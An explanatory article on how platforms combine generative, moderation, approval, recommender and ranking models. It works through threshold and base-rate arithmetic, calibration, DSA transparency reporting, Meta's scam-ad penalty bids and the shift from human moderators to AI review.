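# Systems that combine ranking, recommendation, moderation, generative and approval models: how they work and how they are governed

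## What each model does and how its output becomes an action

Social networks, marketplaces, video sites and advertising platforms mostly run on several machine-learning models at once. One model may write an advertisement, another may estimate whether it breaks a rule, and others determine who sees it and how high it appears. Engineers use the term "compound AI system" for a product that combines several models and tools, each with its own task. Stryker, in *What are compound AI systems?*, credits a 2024 post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab with an early clear account of the idea, though large platforms were building such systems well before then. Each model or set of hand-written rules that does a distinct job in the system is a component.

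### One advertisement, five kinds of model

Suppose somebody submits an ad for an investment scheme to Facebook. The ad is a short, faked video of a well-known politician recommending a trading site, with a link to the site underneath.

Advertisements like this are common enough to concern regulators. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had broken the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. According to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, the ads had gathered billions of impressions (single showings of an ad) in the EU, and some used AI-generated public figures who claimed to have profited from bogus investments. Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

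A generative model probably made the video. Such a model takes an instruction, often with source material, and produces new content such as text, an image or a video. The scammer may have used an outside tool or one of the platform's own. Meta offers advertisers generative features that create or edit ads, and since 2024 it has labelled ads that those features created or significantly edited (Meta, 2025). Companies also use generative models to label or judge content that somebody else made.

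On submission, the ad goes to a moderation classifier. The classifier takes the ad, often with information about the account behind it, and outputs a score that estimates how likely the ad is to break a given rule. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content C violates a policy P. Because each score applies to one policy, the same ad can have a low score for nudity and a high one for fraud.

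An approval engine uses those scores and any other information on file to approve the ad, reject it or refer it to a person. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes a review that relies mainly on automated tools, starts before an ad runs and usually finishes within 24 hours. The review can cover the ad's images, video, text and targeting, as well as the page it links to. Some checks don't use scores. For example, an advertiser of financial products may have to verify its identity and show that the relevant regulator has authorised it, and a simple rule can check whether it has done both.

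If the ad gets through, it joins a large pool of other ads. Each time a user opens the app, a recommender takes the user and the pool as input and outputs a shortlist of ads the user might respond to. *GRACE* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for advertising. The system first discards every ad whose targeting rules exclude the user. A fast retrieval stage, which may search tens of millions of ads, then narrows down the remainder before heavier models score what is left.

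Those heavier models are rankers, which put a shortlist in order. For ads, an auction determines the order. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the company calculates an "effective bid" by combining what the advertiser will pay with the probability of the result the advertiser wants. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* says the auction also considers the ad's quality, so an ad with a smaller bid can beat one with a larger bid. If the investment video wins, it appears on the user's screen.

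Picking items and ordering them are separate jobs mainly because of the computation required. The pool can contain billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), so the recommender has to use very little computation on each one. The ranker, a more careful model, then scores only the items that remain, which *How Platform Recommenders Work*, by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, puts at roughly 500 for a typical large feed. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because somebody can look up the ranker's score for an item in 400th place, but an item that the recommender left out has no such score or rank.

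A model's inputs and outputs are a better guide to what it does than its name. Many services use one word for both jobs, and Thorburn and colleagues use "recommender" for the entire pipeline, including moderation. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls one of TikTok's models a "Ranker", although it judges whether videos break the rules. At Meta, Fang and colleagues built a generative model that does a recommender's work by producing the identifiers of ads instead of scoring a list of them.

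### From score to action

A score has no effect until somebody writes a decision rule for it. The simplest rule has one threshold, the score at which the action changes. *FlexGuard* (2026) is a moderation model that scores items from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. The same item, with a score of 50, is a violation under strict or moderate enforcement but acceptable under loose enforcement.

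If the investment ad scored 0.8 (80 on that scale), the system would block it on any of those three settings. In a feed, the same score might only push a post down the page. A score can also affect what an advertiser pays. In November 2025 Reuters described internal Meta documents in an article that now appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems put the certainty of fraud at 95% or more. Likely scammers below that line had to pay more to win an auction, an arrangement the documents call "penalty bids". The score here applies to the advertiser rather than to a single ad, and an advertiser at 0.8 would stay on the platform but pay more to win auctions. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view, that the purpose was to make suspicious advertisers less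 competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

The score can also lead to no action. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company would wait for somebody to report a less severe violation before acting on it, and that its filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. He called this a trade-off because Meta would catch less of the bad material.

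The trade-off is between two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an item that the system flags although it breaks no rule, and a false negative is a violation that the system misses. Raising the threshold reduces the first kind and adds to the second. Where to stop depends on how bad each one is, and the arithmetic is short. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, writes *p* for the probability that an item is a violation, C_fn for the cost of a miss and C_fp for the cost of a wrongful removal. Leaving the item up has an expected cost of C_fn × *p*. Removing it has an expected cost of C_fp × (1 − *p*). Removal is the cheaper option once *p* exceeds

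C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp).

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.8, and if it is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 0.95. The second ratio shows roughly how cautious a 95% rule is towards the advertiser. Meta may not have weighed wrongful bans against fraud at nineteen to one, however, because penalty bids give it a middle option that the formula leaves out.

Yadav adds a third option, which is to pay a fixed cost to have a person decide. As an invented example, say a miss costs 10, a wrongful removal 40 and a human review 4. Leaving the item alone is cheapest when the probability of a violation is below 0.4, and removing it is cheapest above 0.9. Items between those thresholds, known as the referral band, should go to a reviewer, including the ad at 0.8. If higher labour costs push the cost of a review above 8, the band disappears and no item goes to a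 person, even though the model's predictions are no more certain than before.

Published error figures need care for the same reason. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The denominator is everything people posted, which is hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of even one hundred billion would be 100 million mistakes. The figure doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, which is what someone whose post was removed would want to know. Meta also removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but these figures don't show what share of scam ads it missed.

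### What a score of 0.8 has to mean

This arithmetic assumes that the scores are calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80% of the items that score 0.8 break the rule. A model can sort items well without being calibrated, because sorting only requires that items more likely to break the rule get higher scores.

Many models fail this test. Yadav tested a cheap commercial classifier on 142,658 online comments that human raters had already judged. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of the raters had called it toxic. With this model, even a removal threshold as high as 0.95 would take down many comments on which people were evenly split.

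An average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can hide a much larger gap on one kind of content. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured this gap for several language models used as moderators. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that flags too much, it was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. Some models hardly produce a usable score at all. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that a moderator that writes out its reasoning before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changes almost none of its decisions. When the test allowed it to flag only one harmless item in a hundred, it kept about a tenth of its ability to find harmful ones.

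A score that is well calibrated when a model produces it can be miscalibrated by the time the system uses it. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tracked a relevance score through Microsoft's ad platform. The score was off by under 2 percentage points on average at the model's output and by about 8 points at the auction, although the model had not changed. The filters in between had changed which ads were left, and the remaining ads were less relevant than their scores implied. Because calibration depends on the set of items being scored, a test at the model's output can miss an error that is present when the decision is made.

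### Four ways of joining outputs

The simplest way to combine components is to give one a veto, so that it can block an item whatever the others produce. Ad review rejections and targeting rules both work this way. Fang and colleagues put the veto inside the recommender. As the model builds an ad's identifier piece by piece, the system sets the score of any piece that can lead only to ineligible ads to minus infinity, so the model can't choose that piece however high the predicted interest. A final check still follows, because the veto applies to clusters of ads, and an eligible cluster may contain some ineligible ads.

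In a weighted sum, by contrast, a strong score in one place can make up for a bad one elsewhere. Thorburn and colleagues found this structure in all the major feeds with public documentation. In simplified form, the value of showing a post to a user is

w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share) − w₄ × Pr(low quality),

where the weights w reflect how much the company values each outcome. Suppose the first three terms add up to 1.0 for some post, the penalty weight is 0.5 and the low-quality score is 0.8. The post's value drops to 0.6, which is a demotion. A more exciting post with the same quality score and 2.0 on the engagement terms ends up at 1.6 and still beats a blameless post at 1.0. Outsiders can rarely check the weights, though X has published code for its feed.

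Cascades save money by running a cheap model on everything and an expensive one only on the cases that seem to need it. In the TikTok system, the first stage compares each new video with a bank of known bad ones and drops 97.5% of the traffic. A large multimodal model then answers yes or no about each remaining video, and the system converts the probabilities of those two words into a score. Wang and colleagues put the computing cost at 1.5% of that of running the large model on everything. However, a harmful video unlike anything in the bank may never reach the large model, and they acknowledge that the first stage can cause missed detections. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that raising the small model's confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increased the share of user prompts sent to the large model from 43% to 62% and improved accuracy.

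Finally, one model's output can serve as a signal, an input to another component. Meta's fraud estimate is a signal in the auction, where it affects the price. Clicks are signals too. According to the documents on the Pulitzer Prizes page, users who click on one scam ad tend to be shown more of them, because the personalisation system treats the click as interest. A signal can also be part of a weighted sum, in which case somebody chose its weight and can defend it. If the signal is instead an input to a trained model, training sets how much it counts, and there may be no single number that shows its weight.

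### Who feels the result

For the investment ad, the outputs and their consequences line up roughly as follows.

| Component | Output | Action it can lead to | Person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | Text, image or video | The advertiser publishes the ad | Viewers; the politician whose face it copies |
| Moderation classifier | Probability of a violation | Removal, demotion, a higher price, or nothing | The advertiser; viewers, if it misses |
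| Approval engine | Approve, refuse or refer | The ad runs, does not run, or waits for a person | The advertiser; viewers, if it approves wrongly |
| Recommender | Shortlist for one user | The ad competes for that user's attention, or never does | That user; the advertiser |
| Ranker | Order of the shortlist | First place, a lower place or none | That user; rival advertisers |

A complaint against Meta from the law firm BLB&G (2026) alleges that scam advertisers drive up prices for legitimate ones by bidding in the same auctions. If that is right, a fraud threshold that lets scam ads through raises costs for businesses whose own ads no classifier flagged.

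Suppose a user has watched the video, followed the link and lost her savings. The classifier may have scored the advertiser too low, or it may have correctly given a score of 0.8 when the threshold was 0.95. The approval engine may not have required the regulator's authorisation. The recommender may have chosen the ad because she had clicked on a similar one the week before, and the ranker may have put it first because people like her tend to click. Several of these can be true together, and each component may have worked as its builders intended. It can therefore be unclear which step was wrong and who should have checked it.

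## Moderation classifiers: scores, thresholds and enforcement

To build a moderation classifier, a platform first has to write a rule in enough detail that different people will apply it the same way. A ban on selling weapons, for example, has to specify whether it covers kitchen knives, replica pistols and antique swords. Annotators then apply the rule to real posts. Their answers are the labels, and training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible.

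Annotators disagree about hard cases, so platforms collect several labels for each item. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu et al., 2026) describes test sets of TikTok videos and live streams with at least three independent labels per item and up to six for ambiguous items. A violation label counted as high-confidence only if it led the next most common label by at least two votes. Voting removes individual mistakes, but if the rule is vague or most annotators misread it in the same way, a model trained on the labels learns the mistake.

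### More than removal

Large platforms can remove a post, demote it, cover it with a warning screen, hide it from users under 18, or leave it visible but stop its creator from earning advertising money from it. For example, a platform might remove posts that score above 0.95 for violence, put a warning screen over those between 0.8 and 0.95, and stop recommending those between 0.6 and 0.8.

A ladder like this one (the numbers are invented) doesn't account for how bad a post is, because the score measures only the likelihood of a violation. A film of a real killing that scores 0.7 because the picture is dark would only stop being recommended. Age limits and warning screens make more sense for material that the rules allow but some people shouldn't see, which needs a separate rule with its own labels. Demotion is easier to justify when the classification is uncertain, since a wrongly demoted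 post at least stays online.

Milder actions can grow faster than removals. TikTok (2025) reported that removals following fact-checkers' assessments rose 80% in the first half of 2025, while exclusions from its main "For You" feed rose 123%. Platforms can also separately control which content earns advertising income. TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's code on disinformation, has a separate heading for the systems that decide this. According to the European Commission, users can challenge a "shadow ban" as well as a deletion under the Digital Services Act (DSA). However, users may never notice that their posts are reaching fewer people.

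### Why most flags can be wrong

If 0.5% of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, a classifier that catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts will flag 4,750 violations and 9,950 posts that break no rule. About 68% of the posts it flags are therefore flagged wrongly.

For example, a classifier might screen one million posts, of which 5,000 break a rule. If it catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts, it flags 4,750 violations and 9,950 harmless posts. Only 32% of the 14,700 flagged posts break the rule, so if the platform removes everything flagged, about two removals in three are mistakes. This happens because the base rate, the share of all posts that break the rule, is low. Harmless posts outnumber violations by 199 to one, so even a 1% error rate among them produces more false flags than there are violations.

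Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more violations. The first row of the table below is the example just given, and the other two use invented but plausible figures for the same classifier at higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,750 | 250 | 9,950 | 32% |
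| Middle | 3,500 | 1,500 | 995 | 78% |
| High | 2,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 95% |

Raising the threshold from low to middle prevents about seven wrongful removals for each additional violation left up, while raising it from middle to high prevents fewer than one. A platform that wants 95% of its removals to be correct has to leave up most of the violations here, unless it gets a better classifier or sends uncertain cases to human reviewers.

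Engineers call the share of flags that are correct "precision" and the share of violations caught "recall". "Accuracy" is the share of all decisions that are correct, and it is nearly useless when violations are rare. The low threshold gives an accuracy of 99.0%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.5%.

The base rate also depends on which posts the classifier checks. If the platform ran it only on posts that users had reported, and 20% of those broke the rule, the classifier would catch 190 violations per 1,000 posts and wrongly flag 8 harmless posts, so 96% of its flags would be right. In practice the gain would be smaller, because harmless posts that attract reports probably look more like violations than ordinary posts. Still, this is one reason waiting for reports, as Meta has done with less severe violations since 2025, should reduce wrongful removals.

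### Several classifiers, one verdict

A platform with ten rules has ten scores for each post but must make one decision. Some platforms buy the scores from outside companies, whose models detect specific things in a picture, such as a weapon or a child. In *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, Son, Baek and colleagues (2022) studied how to combine such scores at Hyperconnect, the South Korean company behind the video-chat app Azar. Their example is a service for children that blocks a picture if it shows a child and either a weapon or violence. When the policy changes, the service can change the rule and keep the models, which is much cheaper than labelling everything again.

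Each answer still needs a threshold, and setting thresholds one at a time ignores how errors combine. Suppose the platform removes a post if any of ten classifiers flags it, and each classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts. That rate looks low for a single classifier, but if the ten make their mistakes on different posts, together they wrongly flag 1% of harmless posts, the same 9,950 as before. Combining classifiers with AND reduces wrong flags but misses more of the posts that should be flagged. If two classifiers each catch 80% of those posts and their misses are unrelated, a rule that requires both flags catches only 64%.

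In effect, the platform has one allowance of wrong flags to divide among all its classifiers. If loosening the weapons threshold would catch twenty more violations for each extra wrong flag, and loosening the hate speech threshold only two, more of the allowance should go to weapons. Giving every classifier the same threshold doesn't divide the allowance well either, because uncalibrated scores aren't comparable. Son and colleagues point out that a score of 0.42 may be high enough for one classifier and too low for another.

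They therefore searched for all the thresholds τ₁, …, τₙ together:

maximise recall(τ₁, …, τₙ), subject to precision(τ₁, …, τₙ) ≥ target,

where precision and recall refer to the final verdict. The difficulty is that a threshold is a step. Moving it slightly usually changes no decision at all, so the standard training method, which follows slopes, has no slope to follow. Son and colleagues used a smooth curve in place of each step when calculating slopes, converted scores to ranks so that differently distributed scores became comparable, and added a penalty whenever precision fell below the target. The search took a few seconds and needed no retraining of the models.

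The method was tested on a Korean hate speech dataset with nine categories. At a precision target of 95%, its thresholds caught 85% of the hateful comments, compared with 49% when thresholds were chosen category by category. Setting every threshold to 0.5 missed the precision target. A model trained specifically for the overall verdict caught 87%. On moderation data from Azar, at a precision of 98.5%, the method's recall was 6.5% higher in relative terms than with thresholds that experts had set by hand. The thresholds appear to have been chosen and tested on the same data, in which case the gains on new posts would be smaller.

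The method determines only whether the system acts automatically or leaves the decision to a person. Ten classifiers and four possible actions could require forty thresholds, all set together. Retraining any one classifier can shift its scores enough to make the whole set wrong.

### Rare cases that disappear before training

If a classifier gives violations and harmless posts the same scores, no threshold can separate them. Ye and colleagues studied how such failures arise while they were building a model that processes a video's sound and pictures together. Older systems typically used a few frames and a transcript of the speech. A transcript leaves out screams, gunshots and tone of voice, and it can make a joke read like a threat.

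Their classification covers five failures in how developers build a model, not types of harmful video:

- Filters on the training data remove rare and noisy examples.
- Early audio training stops too soon, so the link between sound and language stays unreliable.
- The model becomes good at transcription but loses sounds and tones that transcription doesn't need.
- Later training on following instructions improves reasoning and weakens speech recognition.
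- Developers pick the model with the best transcription and assume that it will also moderate best.

One experiment compared two mixes of training tasks under the same training budget. The mix that favoured transcription produced an error rate of about 20% on a multilingual speech test, and the mix with more reasoning tasks produced 30%. But the model trained on more reasoning tasks was better at detecting violations, with an average precision of 0.565 against 0.459 on sexual content and 0.580 against 0.517 on violence. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score roughly the share of violations in the test set, which was 0.12 for sexual content and 0.08 for violence, so both models did far better than chance but fell well short of a perfect score of 1.

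The filtering failure matters most for moderation, because every filter involved is sensible. Developers discard files that won't play, clips whose sound and picture don't line up, and recordings where the language detector disagrees with the transcript. Clean recordings in widely spoken languages tend to pass. Ye and colleagues write the result as

q(x) = p(x) × S(x) / (average of S),

where p(x) is how common a type of clip x is on the platform, S(x) is the chance that it survives all the filters, and q(x) is how common it is in the training data. Say that noisy recordings in one minority language make up 1% of uploads, and that the filters keep 10% of them and 60% of everything else. Their share of the training data falls to 0.17%, or about one clip in 600. An enormous collection can therefore contain very little of what the model will later find difficult.

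The remedy is to compare the data before and after filtering by region, language, sound quality and policy area, then loosen filters that remove relevant cases and give more weight to the rare ones that remain. Extra weight doesn't help with types of clip that the filters have removed completely. The paper doesn't count the lost cases or test this remedy separately, so the size of the effect is unknown. Arabic may be a good place to look, because the finished model's average speech error rate was 13% over 18 languages but 46% in Arabic, about twice that of a small Google model.

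### What platforms report

TikTok has some of the clearest figures on automation. It removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them without human review. According to Global Dating Insights, that total includes comments for the first time, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions. These figures imply roughly 2.5 million mistaken automated removals. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) gives a total of about 104 million removed uploads for the first half of 2026.

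There is no reliable industry-wide figure for how much moderation is automated. The DSA has two reporting systems, a public database with an entry for each moderation action and periodic reports with totals. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two for the second half of 2025, the first period under a common template. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their totals but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked almost all of its entries as involving no automation, even though it had supposedly handled nearly all of them on the day the content appeared.

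The reports also have to give error figures for automated moderation. These are the platforms' own numbers, rounded:

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
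| YouTube (user content) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

A low base rate of violations can explain how Facebook's row combines an accuracy of 1.00 with a recall of 0.52. If 0.5% of posts broke the rules, a classifier with that recall and a precision of 0.96 would have an accuracy of 99.7%, which rounds to 1.00, even though it would miss nearly half the violations.

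Other rows are harder to believe, so ranking the platforms by this table would be a mistake. Taken literally, YouTube's figures mean that its automated systems catch 3 in every 2,000 violations in user content and practically all of them in ads. YouTube probably calculated the two figures differently, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether they are comparable. TikTok's recall is 0.938 before rounding, which matches the 93.8% of its removals made without human review. That may be a coincidence, or TikTok may have reported the share of its removals that were automated, which doesn't measure how many violations it missed.

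### What an error rate leaves out

A precision figure usually comes from an audit. The platform takes a random sample of its removals, has experts decide each case again, and counts how often they agree with the original decision. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that the auditors share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they check. The figure therefore shows how consistently the system applies the platform's own rules, and it can be high even if a rule is bad or everyone misreads it in the same way.

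An audit of removed posts can't find missed violations, because the system left those up. To estimate recall, somebody has to search the posts that stayed up, which means reading many harmless ones when violations are rare. The EU template requires accuracy, precision and recall for "automatically removed content", so these figures may not include a classifier's errors when it wrongly demotes posts or cuts off creators' income.

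The law doesn't define "accuracy" either. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform could calculate it as the share of its decisions that it did not overturn after a complaint. The platform could then raise this figure by granting fewer complaints. The rules also don't require platforms to set a target in advance, so a platform can publish a poor figure without missing a target.

Complaints are more useful for setting a minimum error rate than for estimating the actual rate. Since the DSA took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems, according to the Commission. People mostly appeal when they think they have a case, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions are wrong. But if a platform makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them on the original evidence, at least 4.7% were wrong by its own standard,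 however many users never complained. If the platform had claimed an error rate of at most 3%, that claim would be false unless more than a third of the reversals were mistakes. Confirmed user reports similarly set a minimum for missed violations. If the platform also confirms that it missed 140,000 violations, its recall can't be above 88%. Low counts don't show that errors are rare, since they may only mean that few people complained.

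### Replacing human moderators

In March 2026, Meta said that it would move more of its enforcement to advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models. Meta (2026) justified the change by saying that the systems would find and remove severe violations, such as scams, more accurately. Particle News reports that Meta planned to keep people for high-risk decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts.

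Cost is another reason. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests at Meta that used to go to people, and that human review of some types of content could fall by more than 90% by the end of the year. According to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year. TikTok has also cut its moderators for the EU, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026.

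Some Meta employees think the change has gone badly. They told the Guardian in November that the AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down legitimate posts. They also said that cuts of up to half or two-thirds have left some teams too small to correct mistakes. bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also cites the group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the earlier monthly rate. These figures cover only the cases the group recorded and don't show how many takedowns were mistakes.

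Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both sides could be right, because Meta's figures are averages, and a system can outperform human moderators on average while doing worse in Turkish or on political satire. Error rates for each language would help settle the dispute. The DSA requires them, but only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X supplied them for the second half of 2025, and the Facebook and Instagram rates cover a period before the March announcement.

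According to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026), Meta began with Google's Gemini and then switched to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions. When Meta changes a rule or scammers change their methods, the model will need new examples. Meta will have fewer moderators to label them, though it could have another model do it.

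## Automated approval of advertisements, listings and product changes

Advertisements, apps and changes to the platform itself usually have to pass a check before they go live, whereas most posts appear immediately and the platform deals with the bad ones afterwards. The approval engine approves each submission, refuses it or refers it to a person.

An automated approval system usually draws on four kinds of information. An identity check establishes who is applying. Rules settle yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company selling investments holds a licence. Classifiers score the item and often the account behind it. The account's history shows how old the account is and how often it has broken platform rules.

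Meta has been weak at verifying advertisers' identities. According to a Reuters article republished by Carrier Management, most advertisers need only a user account, which takes an email address or phone number, a name and a birth date. A fraudster who loses one account can open another with a clean history. In an internal Meta analysis from 2022, 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products, so a system that treats an empty record as a good one will make many mistakes. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open.

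### Where the thresholds fall

The two ends of the referral band follow from the costs of the three options, as they did for moderation. Let *p* be the probability that an item is bad, L the cost of approving a bad item, G the cost of refusing a good one and r the cost of a human review, which for now is always right. The expected costs are

approve: *p* × L

refuse: (1 − *p*) × G

refer: r.

Let *p* be the probability that an item breaks the rules, L the loss from approving an item that breaks them, G the loss from refusing one that doesn't, and r the cost of human review. The engine should approve an item when *p* is below r/L, because the expected loss from approving it, *p* × L, is then less than r. It should refuse an item when *p* is above 1 − r/G, because the expected loss from refusing it, (1 − *p*) × G, is then less than r. It should refer everything in between to a person. If L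 is 200, G is 20 and r is 2, the engine should approve when *p* is below 0.01 and refuse when *p* is above 0.90.

| Probability that the item is bad | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Cost of referring | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 19.9 | 2 | Approve |
| 0.05 | 10 | 19 | 2 | Refer |
| 0.80 | 160 | 4 | 2 | Refer |
| 0.95 | 190 | 1 | 2 | Refuse |

The lower threshold does not depend on G. So as long as reviews are available, a platform that worries about turning away honest customers has a reason to refuse less often, but no reason to approve more items without review.

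If there are no reviewers, the earlier formula for removals applies, and the engine should refuse an item when *p* exceeds G/(G + L). With the same costs, this threshold is 0.09, so the engine should refuse an item even if it is nine times more likely to be good than bad. A threshold of 0.95 again means treating a wrongful refusal as 19 times as bad as a wrongful approval.

These costs fall on different people. The victim of a scam bears most of L, while the platform pays for the review and loses the revenue when it turns a customer away. If a platform counts G in full but only 1 of the 200 that a wrongful approval costs, its threshold without review becomes 20/21, or about 0.95. A review costing 2 would also never be worthwhile, because approving even a certain fraud would cost the platform only 1. A platform with a 95% threshold isn't necessarily ignoring victims, though. If its scores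 are overconfident, a score of 0.95 may correspond to a true fraud probability of 0.6, and a high threshold is then a crude correction.

### Meta's scam advertisers

The best-documented 95% threshold is Meta's. According to an internal document described in Reuters articles on the Pulitzer Prizes website, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to a second document, users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Those ads brought in about $7 billion a year, according to a third document's estimate.

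Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it counted many legitimate ads and that Meta had later found the true figure to be lower, but he declined to give that figure. His objection is plausible for the $16 billion, which also covers illegal gambling and banned medical products. It applies less clearly to the $7 billion, which was already limited to the more obvious cases.

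The fraud score that Meta uses for bans and penalty bids also indirectly affects people's feeds, because the auction decides which ads they see. The personalisation system then shows more scam ads to people who click on one.

These effects can combine badly. In an invented example, a scam ad bids $10 for each person who signs up. The ranker gives a typical user a 0.1% chance of signing up and someone who has clicked on scams before a 0.5% chance, so showing the ad is worth 1 cent for the first user and 5 cents for the second. A rival ad is worth 0.8 cents for either user, so the scam wins both auctions. If the penalty halves the scam's bid, its value drops to 0.5 cents and 2.5 cents, and it loses the auction for the typical user but still wins the one for the user who has clicked on scams. Any penalty that lowers bids will tend to protect the least susceptible users first. Total scam reports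 could fall, as Stone said they did in Meta's tests, while the most susceptible users saw little change.

A penalty can still make sense for a narrow range of scores. With L at 200, G at 20 and no reviewers, suppose a penalty prevents 40% of the harm from a fraudster and costs an honest advertiser 5. The penalty then has the lowest expected cost for scores between about 0.06 and 0.11, and above that range the platform should refuse. To justify penalties for scores up to 0.95, a platform would have to give far less weight to the victims' losses.

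In 2024, Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Under the policy, Meta responded by charging the company higher prices. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company, but did not say when. Reuters looked for the company's registered address and found that it did not exist.

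### Limits on enforcement

An advertiser's size, as well as its score, affected how Meta treated it. According to a 2024 document, a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Some difference is reasonable, because larger advertisers run more ads and would collect more strikes at the same rate of violations. However, a limit on the share of ads that break the rules would treat both fairly, unlike a strike count that ignores the number of ads.

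In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers also could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge told staff in writing, "We have specific revenue guardrails", and said the allowance covered revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake as well as from scams.

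For comparison, Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a public figure. The allowance equals about 4% of that, but it would let the team block more than 4% of these ads by revenue, because when a scam ad leaves an auction, another ad takes the space and pays for it. A limit like this replaces the cost calculation, because the team can lower its threshold only until the allowance runs out, however much the next scam would cost its victims. Wrongly blocking legitimate ads uses up the same allowance, so a less accurate classifier leaves the team able to block fewer scams.

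According to the documents, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. One document, from November 2024, said that six months' revenue from the legally risky ads would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. It also said the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy. Meta did plan to reduce the share of its revenue that came from problem ads, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

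More accurate scores would not have caught every scam. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and its staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The other 77%, which included ads for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A classifier trained on those rules could correctly give such ads a low score.

### Ads that ran while they waited

A referral normally stops an item until a person has looked at it. But when Meta's systems flagged an ad from one of its main advertising agencies in China, the ad kept running until a human reviewer reached it, which could take days or never happen. According to an internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time to "accomplish their objectives by gaining massive impressions".

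Leaving the ad up during review changes the thresholds a great deal. If half the harm happens before the review, referring an item costs r + *p* × L/2 instead of r. With the earlier costs, the value of *p* above which refusing costs less than referring falls from 0.90 to 0.15. A platform that keeps suspicious ads running should therefore refuse many more of them without review, but Meta refused fewer for these agencies.

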